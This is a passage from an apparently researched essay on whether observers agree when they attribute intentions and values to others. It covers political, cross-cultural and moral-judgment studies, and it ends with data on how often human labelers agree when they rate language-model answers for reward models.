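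Kahan and colleagues attribute these disagreements to the unconscious influence of group loyalties. The observers may instead have reasoned well from different expectations. Suppose one observer thinks 20% of anti-abortion protesters outside a clinic mean to intimidate people, and another thinks 60% do. Both consider the shouting in the video twice as likely from someone who means to intimidate as from someone who doesn't. By the rule used in inverse planning, the first should now put the probability of intimidation at 33% and the second at 75%, so they disagree even though neither has misread the video.

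If these two observers saw five independent clues of the same strength, they would reach 89% and 98%, so more evidence would bring them closer together. But it might not if they also disagreed about what intimidation looks like, because behavior that one counted as a clue might mean nothing to the other. The protest study shows that observers use the cause to interpret behavior, but it doesn't show how much of this comes from loyalty and how much from ordinary inference. Ordinary inference is a weaker justification for disagreeing about whether somebody physically blocked the way.

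### Which desire belongs to the person

A man might be attracted to other men and believe that acting on this would be a sin. To say what he values, an observer has to decide whether to count the attraction or the belief as the man's own. His behavior may not settle this, because he might act on the attraction one week and on the belief the next.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see someone's "true self" in behavior they themselves considered good than in behavior they considered bad. When liberals and conservatives disagreed about what was good, they also disagreed about which behavior reflected a person's true self.

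In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the three original studies with 803 Americans. In the political study, participants read about people who had changed and rated whether something deep within each person had always been calling them to the new way of life. Four changes were in a conservative direction, such as from atheist to religious or from homosexual to heterosexual. Four were in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian or from greedy to generous. The table gives the average ratings on a nine-point scale.

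| Observers | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each saw more of the true self in changes toward their own values. Their ratings differed by 1.74 points on the conservative changes but only 0.54 on the liberal ones, perhaps because conservatives also approve of generosity. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen conservative would rate the conservative changes higher than a randomly chosen liberal would about 80% of the time.

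The political effect was much larger in the replication than in the original study of 201 people. The match between an observer's politics and the direction of the change explained about 4% of the relevant variation in ratings in the original and 35% in the replication. The original made everyone choose between liberal and conservative, while the replication also offered "independent" and "other". That doesn't explain the increase, because an analysis that placed all 803 people in the replication on a political scale gave 34%. Political attitudes may have hardened between the two studies, or the original may have been too small to measure the effect well. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Lee and Feldman's as the only replication so far.

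"True self" is a vague phrase, and participants may have used it to express approval. But observers' morals also affect more ordinary attributions. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) cites earlier research which found that observers' beliefs about what someone values, and about whether that person has shown weakness of will, depend on whether the observers consider the behavior good or bad.

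This is a serious problem for learning values from observers' judgments. Some observers called the act of the man in the donut shop weak-willed, which implies that it was a mistake. If observers say this because they disapprove of the act, a machine that learns from them will record their values as the target's. The people in Cologne made a similar substitution when they applied their own standard of patience to strangers.

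### Love on one side and hatred on the other

In group conflicts, the observers and the targets are often enemies. Waytz, Young and Ginges asked people whether each side acted out of love for its own group or hatred of the other (*Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, 2014).

Waytz and colleagues asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans to rate love and hatred as motives of either their own party or the other party. Those who rated their own party gave love an average of 4.47 and hatred 3.63, while those who rated the other party gave love 3.53 and hatred 4.56. This pattern did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans.

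They also asked representative samples of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why people on each side supported violence. Higher numbers mean a stronger motive.

| Motive | Israelis' rating | Palestinians' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Israelis' love of their own side | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Israelis' hatred of the other side | 2.30 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians' love of their own side | 2.23 | 3.34 |
| Palestinians' hatred of the other side | 3.27 | 3.29 |

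The two populations gave nearly the same average rating for how much hatred motivated Palestinians, but they disagreed about whether love motivated Palestinians as much as hatred did. Their disagreement about Israelis was mainly over hatred. A survey limited to Palestinians' hatred would have missed the disagreements over Palestinians' love and over both motives in Israelis.

These are averages, so they don't show how closely individuals on one side agreed with each other, or which side was right. People know more about their own motives than their enemies do, but they also have more reason to flatter themselves. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, without implying that the answers are wrong.

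Some of the disagreement disappeared when people were offered money for accuracy. In another experiment, 331 Democrats and Republicans first rated their own party. Half were then offered money for rating the other party accurately.

| Who rated whom | Love | Hatred |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, rating their own party | 4.66 | 4.09 |
| Unpaid, rating the other party | 3.89 | 5.27 |
| Paid for accuracy, rating the other party | 4.70 | 4.35 |

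When participants were paid for accuracy, their average ratings of the other party came close to what people reported about their own party. Participants could evidently give a more charitable account of their opponents than they usually did. But they may have taken "accurate" to mean "what the other party would say about itself", in which case they were predicting an answer they didn't believe. Payment also made people slightly more optimistic about resolving the conflict, which suggests that at least some of them took the charitable account seriously.

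Observers may give different answers when asked what someone's motives are and when asked how that person would describe them, so the instructions can change how far observers seem to agree. Answers to the second question are easier to check.

### Seeing intent in ambiguous acts

Some observers may also see intent more often than others, whichever side the actor is on. The psychologist Evelyn Rosset proposed that people automatically interpret every action as intended and need extra effort to see it as an accident, and some people may make that effort less often. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) looked for such differences. They also report that one attempt to replicate Rosset's experiments failed.

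Participants received 12 short sentences, such as "She kicked the dog". For each one, they described the scene that came to mind and then marked the act as on purpose or by accident. The number of acts marked as intended per participant ranged from 4 to 10 in one group of 86 students and from 1 to 12 in a second group of the same size.

Chance can produce much of this apparently large difference between people. If everyone had the same tendency to see intent and judged each sentence independently, the scores would still have a standard deviation of about 1.7. The actual standard deviation was 1.52 in the first group, so those scores provide no evidence of a general readiness to see intent. In the second group it was 2.41, which suggests that people really differed. The researchers had excluded 16 people from the first group, including some with unusual scores, and this may have hidden a real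 difference.

In both groups, people who saw more intent believed slightly more in conspiracies, which fits a general tendency to see intent. But in the second group they were no more likely to attribute feelings and intentions to animals and objects, so the tendency doesn't seem to extend to everything people can treat as having a mind.

Neither group took the test twice. Varrier and colleagues provide better evidence that such differences last, because their observers' thresholds for seeing a fight between two dots were moderately stable over one or two months. Participants in the sentence task also weren't interpreting the same behavior. One person reading "He set the house on fire" might imagine an arsonist, while another imagines a dropped cigarette.

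### The objection that these cases are unusual

All these researchers chose material on which people were likely to differ. They used protests over abortion and gay soldiers, one of the world's longest conflicts, and a case that had divided judges. Brotherton and French chose their 12 sentences from a list of 34 because between 27% and 69% of people had read each one as intentional. At those rates, two people would agree only 50% to 61% of the time. The list also included "She burnt the meal", which almost everybody read as an accident.

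These results don't measure how often people disagree in ordinary life. Most human behavior has no political meaning, and liberals and conservatives would probably attribute the same motives to people catching buses. But eight Supreme Court justices thought the chase was an easy case, and about a quarter of the public disagreed with them about the ramming. If people can't tell which cases are contested, they have to measure agreement before they can restrict a standard to the uncontested ones.

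People can also disagree where there is no moral dispute. In the nonpolitical part of Lee and Feldman's replication, participants clearly judged recovering from alcoholism as good and falling into it as bad. But when asked to choose what caused the recovery, 267 of 408 chose the person's true self and 133 chose the "surface self", meaning things learned from society or other people. For the fall into alcoholism, 139 of 395 chose the true self and 238 the surface self. Two participants picked at random would give the same answer about 53% of the time for the recovery and 49% for the fall.

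A standard for inferring values also has to work in some contested cases. A machine hardly needs a panel of observers to infer that a man running for a bus wants to catch it. A panel is more useful when a person is torn between a religious belief and a desire, but its answer in such cases can depend on the observers' politics.

### Why more observers from one group don't help

Averaging removes the differences between members of a group and leaves the difference between groups. Suppose one panel contains n liberals and another n conservatives. If d is the difference between the two groups' true averages, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations within them, then

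expected squared gap between the panels = d² + (s₁² + s₂²)/n.

Only the second term shrinks as the panels grow. For the conservative changes in Lee and Feldman's study, d is 1.74 and the standard deviations are 1.48 and 1.33. With one observer on each side, the expected squared gap is about 7.0, and the difference between the groups accounts for 43% of it. With 100 on each side, it falls to about 3.1, and the difference accounts for 99%.

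When liberal and conservative observers are pooled, the overall result depends on how many of each there are. With the study's 414 liberals and 218 conservatives, the combined average is 5.92 for liberal changes and 5.49 for conservative ones, so the observers as a whole see liberal changes as reflecting the true self more. If there were 414 conservatives and 218 liberals, and each group gave the same average ratings, the figures would be 5.76 and 6.03, and the observers would reach the opposite conclusion about the same people.

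## Intentions across cultures

People whose societies share neither a language nor a legal system might read intentions even more differently than liberals and conservatives in one country do. The largest experiment on the subject found big differences between societies, but it mainly measured how much weight people give to intentions when they judge a wrong, rather than whether they agree about what someone intended.

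A case from the Toraja of Indonesia shows the difference between attributing an intention and giving it weight in a verdict. Two men were spending the night on an eel bridge when one cut the other's leg, thinking it was an eel. The injured man bled to death, and the other had to pay two buffaloes. *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) quotes the case from an old ethnography, which plainly treats the cut as a mistake. A judge elsewhere might also have called it a mistake but let the man go without paying. The Toraja and the judge would then agree that the man didn't intend to cut his companion, but disagree about how much that should change the verdict.

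### Four wrongs in ten societies

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Two were Western (Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine). The other eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners, including the Himba of Namibia, the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji, and the Shuar and Tsimane', two groups that also took part in studies of movement.

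In each story, a man hit someone, took someone's bag, poisoned the village well or ate a forbidden food. Each act came in four versions. In one the man acted on purpose, and in another he acted by accident, for example because he mistook the bag for his own. The other two left out his intention and gave him either a reason to do it, such as seeing expensive jewelry in the bag, or a reason not to, such as seeing only cheap lettuce. Every participant heard one story about each act, each in a different version, and then rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what other people would think of him.

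The three ratings were correlated, so Barrett and colleagues analyzed them together. They also grouped deliberate acts with acts the man had a reason to commit as "high intent", and accidents with acts he had a reason to avoid as "low intent". Across all societies, the odds of a judgment one step harsher were about five times as high for high-intent acts as for low-intent ones.

The table illustrates such a change for a hypothetical group in which half rate the low-intent act as "bad" or worse (odds of 1 to 1). It gives the share who would then rate the high-intent act that harshly.

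| Act | Odds multiplied by | Share rating the high-intent act "bad" or worse |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 5 | 83% |
| Theft | 20 | 95% |
| Poisoning the well | 7 | 88% |
| Eating forbidden food | 1.5 | 60% |

The effect for forbidden food narrowly missed statistical significance. Intent had the largest effect in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant overall effect in Yasawa or among the Himba. In the statistical model, the typical multiplier is e^1.62, or about 5, and the exponent has a standard deviation of 0.51 between societies. The multiplier should therefore lie between e^1.11 and e^2.13, or roughly 3 and 8, in about two-thirds of societies like these.

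Results for a single story in a single society are much less certain. The study had about 32 people per society, and each heard only one version of each act, so on average only eight people in a society judged the accidental theft. People in the same society also differed in how harshly they judged in general. In the same model, the standard deviation of this general harshness was 0.90 within a society and 1.03 between societies.

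### Which excuses people accept

In a second set of stories, a man hits someone, and his excuse varies from story to story. The Himba did not hear these stories, so Curtin and colleagues' results for them cover nine societies.

- Self-defense and necessity lowered the severity of judgments everywhere. In the necessity story, the man hits someone who is in his way as he rushes to put out a fire. People in Storozhnitsa thought both acts deserved praise, and people in Los Angeles thought so of self-defense.

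- Insanity and mistake of fact were strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but made no difference on Yasawa. In the mistake story, the man steps in to stop a fight that turns out to be a game.

- Different moral beliefs excused nobody. The man sincerely believed that hitting a weak person was a good way to toughen him up, and no society judged him more leniently than an ordinary attacker.

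Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society take some reasons for acting into account, but that societies differ in which reasons they accept and for which acts. They cite self-defense and necessity as evidence that even Yasawans consider the reasons behind an act.

Saxe (2016), in *Moral status of accidents*, compares two men who each punched someone. One mistook a game for an attack on his son, and the other was running to a fire that someone else had already put out, so neither punch did any good. People everywhere except Los Angeles judged the first man much more harshly. Saxe suggests that they were considering what each man believed and what he should have known.

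A simpler explanation is that people looked only at the circumstances and ignored what either man believed. That would produce the same verdicts, because the fire was real but the attack on the son was not. Any bystander can also see a knife attack. The excuses that worked everywhere were ones that bystanders could check, while those that worked only in some places depended on the man's state of mind.

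### Whether people agreed about the intention

Barrett and colleagues also asked participants whether the man had acted on purpose or by accident, which is the closest the study came to measuring attribution. They used the question to check that people had understood the stories, and put the answers in a supplement. Saxe reports that Yasawans, whose moral judgments depended least on intent, clearly distinguished the deliberate acts from the accidents when asked directly.

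That is good evidence that the Yasawans' verdicts were not due to a failure to distinguish accidental from intentional acts. But it is only weak evidence that people from different societies agree when they have to work out an intention, because a participant who hears that a man tripped and then says he hit someone by accident is repeating part of the story.

The stories about jewelry and lettuce are a better test, because listeners aren't told whether the man took the bag on purpose. One listener may assume that nobody steals lettuce, so the man must have taken the bag by mistake. Another may think a thief takes whatever he can get. If the second listener judges both men equally harshly, it will look as if intent counted for little, although the listener may have concluded that both men were stealing. The low-intent group therefore mixes differences in the intentions people attribute with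 differences in how much weight they give them. This probably didn't distort the overall result much, since the stories with stated intentions had a similar effect, but it could distort the result for a particular society.

A verdict alone is also poor evidence of whether people thought the harm was deliberate. Suppose half of all harmful acts are deliberate. In one society, people punish 90% of deliberate harms and 20% of accidents, so when they punish someone, there is an 82% chance that they think the harm was deliberate. In another society, they punish 90% and 85%, and the chance is only 51%. To infer attributions from punishments, a researcher would first need to know how much weight each society gives to intent.

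Mercier (2016), in *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, found in the supplement that Yasawans rated high-intent acts as somewhat worse and more deserving of punishment, as people elsewhere did. But they expected low-intent acts to do more damage to a man's reputation than high-intent ones. These tendencies partly cancel out when the three ratings are combined. The reputation rating also reflects participants' predictions of what their neighbors will think, as well as their own views. The reversal may be due to chance, since there were so few participants per society. Mercier suggests that, if it is real, Yasawans may value competence more than good intentions.

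He also suggests why people might discount a lack of intent even when they understand it. Anyone can disguise a deliberate wrong as an accident or claim afterward that it was one, so that excuse carries little weight where people have little trust in each other.

### Whether the questions meant the same thing everywhere

Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, doubts that the numbers can be compared at all, because ideas such as "bad person", "on purpose" and "punish" may differ too much between languages, and people may have understood the task differently.

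Sperber's main example is Yasawa. He points out that Yasawans judged every act with the same mildness, though others described them as judging every act equally harshly. They may have thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft story was also strange to them, because it takes place among people who don't know each other, and nearly all Yasawans do. Earlier research found that Yasawans consider it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from fellow villagers.

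A habit of choosing the middle answer, which would make any group seem to ignore intent, can't fully explain the Yasawans' responses, because they treated self-defense and necessity as excuses and distinguished deliberate acts from accidents. The unfamiliar setting of the theft is harder to dismiss as an explanation, especially since societies differed more in how much intent mattered for theft than for any other act.

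Clark Barrett, replying to Sperber, accepted that some or all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. He defended collecting comparable data from many places first and explaining it later. He also argued that the questions captured moral judgments, because people who called an act very bad also wanted the man punished and expected others to think badly of him. Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked whether Barrett could consistently make both this argument and his concession about interpretation. If people may have understood the stories differently, the data show variation in answers but not necessarily in moral judgment.

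Sperber would have preferred anthropologists to study each society separately first, asking which harms its members judge differently when they are accidental, and then to compare societies. This would make it easier to tell whether societies give intentions different weight or understand them differently, though the results would be harder to put on one scale.

### Norms against speculating about minds

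In parts of the Pacific, people say that nobody can know what is in another person's mind, or that it is wrong to guess aloud. Anthropologists call this opacity of mind. According to Curtin and colleagues, people in many of these societies disapprove of public speculation about others' thoughts and may punish those who gossip about intentions. Among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, when a child says that someone is sad, an adult may correct this to something visible, such as that the person is crying.

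Researchers disagree about whether such norms change what people think or only what they say. Saxe suggests that Yasawans' answers to an interviewer follow the rule for public talk and may differ from their private thoughts.

*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) describes research by the anthropologist Alan Rumsey among the Ku Waru in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. In the legal disputes he transcribed, people almost never attributed a specific thought to someone else, and said that only God could know a person's reasons. Yet Ku Waru parents and young children talked about lying and deceit much more than North American families did. Rumsey concludes that the norm against attributing thoughts to others makes people wary of what others say about their own intentions, and that the Ku Waru think about other people's intentions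 as much as anyone does.

On this account, a Ku Waru witness who says that only God knows why a man did something is declining to attribute an intention. Most studies of agreement would not record this, because they make observers choose an answer.

McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies*, tested the effect of the norm in Fiji. They compared indigenous Fijians on Yasawa, who have the norm, with Indo-Fijians, who do not, and with North Americans. Participants judged stories about accidents, deliberate harms and failed attempts to do harm. Indigenous Fijians gave less weight to intentions, judging accidents more harshly than either of the other groups did.

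The researchers also prompted some participants to focus on thoughts and others on actions. The thoughts prompt led indigenous Fijians to give more weight to intentions, and it affected them more than it affected the other groups. Curtin and colleagues argue that the norm must therefore affect thinking, because a reminder should change nothing if Yasawans already had the man's intentions in mind and deliberately left them out of their answers.

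But when a researcher's reminder brings up thoughts, a polite participant may also conclude that it is acceptable to talk about them. The experiment can't distinguish a person who has just started to consider the intention from one who now feels free to mention it.

A separate study by McNamara's group measured something closer to attribution. It used an adult version of the false-belief task, in which participants predict what a character will do when she doesn't know something they know, such as that an object is no longer where she left it. Indigenous Fijians based their predictions on the character's false belief less often than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. They also reported thinking less about other people's minds, but the norm could influence such reports because they are public statements.

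This task measures how often people give the answer that follows from what the character believes. A lower score does not show that people are unable to work out her belief. But if one observer expects her to look where she left the object and another expects her to look where it is now, they disagree about what she will do next, and moral weight can't explain the difference. Of the evidence from Fiji, this result is the best reason to suspect that people there sometimes attribute different beliefs.

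### Kinship and the punishment of accidents

Curtin and colleagues suggest why a society might ignore intentions on purpose. Suppose someone from one clan kills someone from another. Both clans can agree on who killed whom, but the killer's relatives are sure it was an accident and the victim's relatives are sure it was murder. Everyone belongs to one side or the other, so nobody can settle the matter impartially, but a rule based only on the death avoids the dispute.

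Disagreement about intentions may be one reason for the rule. Israelis and Palestinians disagree about each other's motives in much the same way, so the problem isn't limited to societies with clans. The proposed solution is to stop using attributions of intention where observers can't agree on them.

To test the link with kinship, Curtin and colleagues reanalyzed responses to the stories of theft, violence, poison and food. For each of the ten societies, an ethnographer who didn't know the hypothesis filled in a survey on practices such as cousin marriage, extended households and clans. The researchers combined nine of these practices into an index of kinship intensity. The more intensive a society's kinship, the less intent affected people's judgments of theft, hitting and poisoning. The result for forbidden food was too weak to establish the same pattern.

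People in every society studied judged intentional hitting about equally harshly. The societies disagreed mostly about accidental hitting, which those with intensive kinship seemed to judge more harshly.

The evidence that kinship is the cause is modest, because it covers only ten societies and some fit the pattern poorly. Yasawa and the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea had the most intensive kinship. On Yasawa, high-intent and low-intent acts differed in judged severity by 0.08 standard deviations, but among the Sursurunga the difference was 0.85, compared with 1.35 in Los Angeles. The Himba have less intensive kinship than the Sursurunga, yet intent had no significant overall effect on their judgments.

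The statistical model probably also makes the result look more certain than it is. It allows societies to differ in how harshly they judge overall, but assumes that only kinship affects how much weight they give intent. If other factors also affect that weight, such as schooling or a norm about minds, their effects can be mistaken for an effect of kinship or make the margin of error for kinship too small.

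The historical record gives less support. Curtin and colleagues searched ethnographies of 146 societies for strict liability, a rule that holds people responsible for harm whether or not they meant it. Only 38 societies had enough information. Of these, 16 had such rules, 12 did not, and 10 were in between, for example because an accidental killer owed a payment but not his life. The odds of strict liability were 1.4 times as high for each standard deviation increase in kinship intensity, but the margin of error ran from 0.66 to 3.2, so the true relationship could be positive or negative. Three-quarters of the cases of strict liability involved deaths, and people may have judged smaller harms differently.

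### The same people, different wrongs

Barrett and Saxe argue against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intentions, because the same people care in some situations and not in others. In Madagascar, one of their examples, many people believe that incest causes crop failures and deaths even if the couple didn't know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. But the same people treat someone who breaks a neighbor's bucket by accident quite differently from someone who breaks it on purpose. Astuti and Bloch (2015) studied these beliefs in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* and found that people understand the role of intention even in cases of incest. The people they studied are also concerned with a more troubling question, which is about society as a whole rather than who is to blame.

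Americans also ignore intentions in some cases. An American who keeps a dangerous wild animal is liable for injuries it causes, whatever precautions he took. In experiments, Americans without legal training paid little attention to intent when someone broke a speed limit, but considered it when someone drove recklessly. American students also thought that a truck driver's accident created more liability if the trip was for business.

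These examples show that no society in the research ignores intentions altogether. Barrett and Saxe also claim that most of the variation is between situations, not between societies, but the data from the ten societies support this less strongly. The figure they cite for how differently societies rated the four acts measures the severity of judgments regardless of intent. The effect of intent varied almost as much between acts (0.25) as between societies (0.26).

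They also point out that a difference in weight may really be a disagreement about what counts as a reasonable mistake. People who depend on scarce water may think nobody should put a substance in a well without being sure what it is. They could agree that the man didn't know it was poison, excuse honest mistakes in general, and still blame him for carelessness. Judging someone careless is also an attribution, and people within one country often disagree about it. American courts have reached opposite verdicts on whether it is negligent to skip a precaution that few people take.

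The weak effect for forbidden food may also have a simple explanation. In Los Angeles the food was dog meat, and Barrett told Sperber that people there were neutral about eating it, whether or not the man knew what it was. People who see nothing wrong with an act have no reason to judge it less harshly when it is accidental. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review newer experiments that give people the same information about intent for disgusting acts as for harmful ones. In these experiments intent matters equally for both, and a study in Iran, where ideas of purity are especially important, found the same.

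### How a moral judgment changes the attribution

When a story states the intention, it is easy to separate what intention people attribute from how much weight they give it. In ordinary life, an observer's moral judgment can affect what he thinks the person intended. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a speeding driver causes an accident. Observers attributed worse states of mind to him, such as recklessness, if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary gift. In other experiments, people said that a harmful side effect was intentional but that a helpful one was not. Severe harm also leads observers to infer more carelessness. If societies differ in what they consider bad or severe, they may therefore also disagree about intentions, even if everyone reasons in the same way.

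People may also differ in when they hold someone responsible for an intended harm. Suppose a woman is driving to her rival's house to commit murder, thinking about the killing, and accidentally runs the rival over on the way. *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility* (2016), which used cases like this, found that Canadians held the actor responsible if she had the harmful goal in mind, even if the harm was an accident. Chinese participants held her responsible if she acted with awareness and control, even if she wasn't thinking about her goal at that moment. South Asian participants gave similar answers to the Chinese participants.

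Because these are judgments of responsibility, they measure how much weight observers give to two parts of an intention, the goal and the control over the act. Observers could agree about both parts and still disagree about whether she was responsible for the death. The same study found a similar difference by gender, with men giving more weight to the goal and women to control.

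## How often people agree when they label answers from language models

Companies that train language models pay people, called labelers, to compare answers to the same request and say which is better. Each judgment is called a preference label. Researchers often have several people label the same pair of answers and publish how often individuals agree, which many studies of attribution don't do. But these figures measure agreement about someone else's wishes only if the labelers had to judge those wishes, and often they had to judge something else.

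### From labels to a reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used labels to teach a language model to summarize posts from the website Reddit. Labelers read a post and two summaries and chose the better one. From these choices the researchers trained a reward model, a program that gives each summary a single score r. The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

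P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Two summaries with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring summary's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The formula for these chances is the same as the one for random errors in inverse planning when there are two options. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that the new summaries it writes get higher scores.

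In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to requests of all kinds and produced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

The formula gives each answer one score, regardless of who is judging it. If 70% of labels favor A over B, the best fit puts A's score ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, above B's. As with the split vote on the man in the donut shop, the gap is the same whether the labelers were all unsure or were divided into two groups with opposite preferences. Many developers take a majority vote before training, so the reward model is trained only on the result that A won.

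### Three questions a labeler can answer

A labeler can say which answer she likes, which would serve the person who wrote the request, or which follows the company's rules. Only the second judgment attributes needs to someone else. Two labelers can like different answers without disagreeing about any fact, and a labeler who applies a rule may not need to think about the user at all.

Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT's labelers to infer what the user intended and to skip requests that were very unclear. Their examples of helpful behavior include "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", which requires a labeler to tell a mistake from a preference. The instructions for the final evaluation also included a company rule that being truthful and harmless is usually more important than being helpful. Under the same instructions, labelers had to consider which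 answer they themselves would rather receive in borderline cases.

The rule also changed during the project. Labelers had to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data. The same pair of answers could therefore get opposite labels at the two stages, even if nobody changed their mind about what the user wanted.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers didn't write the requests and could have misread what the users intended. Agreement between labelers can't measure how often this happened.

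In their summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, and hired labelers because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. A summary had to convey the post faithfully to someone who would read only the summary.

Anthropic's early data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), came closer to measuring personal preference because the crowdworkers who labeled the model's answers were also the users talking to it. However, Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest.

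### Early agreement figures

In a forerunner of these projects, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers picked the best of several texts. Their choices matched the researchers' 44% of the time in one task and 38% in another. These figures are low partly because agreement is less likely when there are more than two texts to choose from. Stiennon and colleagues also report that the labelers in that project had a different idea of quality from the researchers. They therefore gave their own labelers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions.

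The table shows how often people agreed in the later projects. The last column assumes that chance agreement is 50%, which ignores ties.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: labelers with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| Summaries: researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT: labelers who produced training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT: labelers who did not | 77.3% | 0.55 |
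| Anthropic: researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | 0.26 |

The chance-corrected values are well below the usual standard of 0.8, though Ouyang and colleagues call their agreement rates "quite high" for such a complex task. Selecting labelers did not visibly increase agreement. OpenAI chose the people who produced its training data partly because they agreed with the researchers in a screening test, but the second group, who took no such test, agreed with each other slightly more often.

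Anthropic describes its 63% agreement as poor. The company had selected crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations and didn't filter them by agreement. Anyone reading another person's conversation also has to guess what that person wanted, which may have lowered the figure further.

Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's labelers into five groups and trained reward models on labels from four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by labelers in the group left out, so most of what they learned about one set of labelers also applied to another set recruited in the same way.

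### What labelers disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined why labelers disagree. They obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets whose publishers had released only the combined labels. Most of the requests in these datasets came from real users of language models.

- MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers and four labels for each pair. Labelers said which answer they preferred, and whether it was slightly or significantly better, or called a tie.

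- HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labelers each. Labelers rated the overall helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

MultiPref asked labelers about their own preferences. HelpSteer2 asked its labelers about helpfulness, which is closer to asking what someone else wants, since an answer has to be helpful to somebody. But they could still have pictured themselves as the user.

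Agreement was low for both MultiPref (weighted kappa 0.268) and HelpSteer2 (0.389). Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Agreement was similarly low for *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, in which 468 online workers rated 900 answers. Krippendorff's alpha between each person and the average of the others was 0.320. Alpha between two individuals would be lower, probably around 0.2.

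Zhang and colleagues call a pair of answers diverging if labelers disagreed about which was better and at least one had a significant preference. In total, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some labelers significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

The share of diverging pairs depends on how many people label each pair, so it can't be compared directly with how often two labelers agree. If four labelers each independently depart from the answer most people prefer 10% of the time, the four will split on 34% of pairs, although any two of them will agree on 82%. The published version of HelpSteer2 also shows more agreement than there was among the labelers, because its makers removed the pairs with the most disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back.

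They then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
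| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
| Errors, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
| Answering versus refusing | 5% | 4% |

For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Labelers disagreed about which of two answers was better, one 356 words long and the other 53. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database program. In one answer, the model introduced itself as a server and described its virtues. The other answer showed the prompt where a user would type a command.

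The labelers who split over the database had probably understood the user differently, but those who split over the necklace may only have preferred different lengths. Disagreements about how technical an answer should be can also involve attribution, because labelers have to guess how much the user knows. Requests with several readings and differences in technical level together account for at most about 30% of diverging pairs. Some disagreements over length or format may also come from different ideas about the user, but we can't tell from the labels alone.

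Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from labelers' individual preferences, not their mistakes. More than 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. This is plausible, but these causes are also attributions, which the researchers inferred from the answers and labels. When three of them categorized the same new examples, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. A difference in length is also weak evidence that length decided the choice. A labeler in a hurry might pick the longer answer because it looks thorough, but choose differently if she read both carefully.

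### How reward models treat a divided vote

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when people are divided about them. To check whether models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained several on each dataset, some on the majority vote and some on every individual label, and tested them on 500 other pairs.

One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings from combined labels. The table gives the average difference between its scores for the two answers.

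| How labelers had judged the pair | Difference in scores |
|---|---|
| Agreed that one answer was better | 1.57 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |
| Diverged | 1.22 |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

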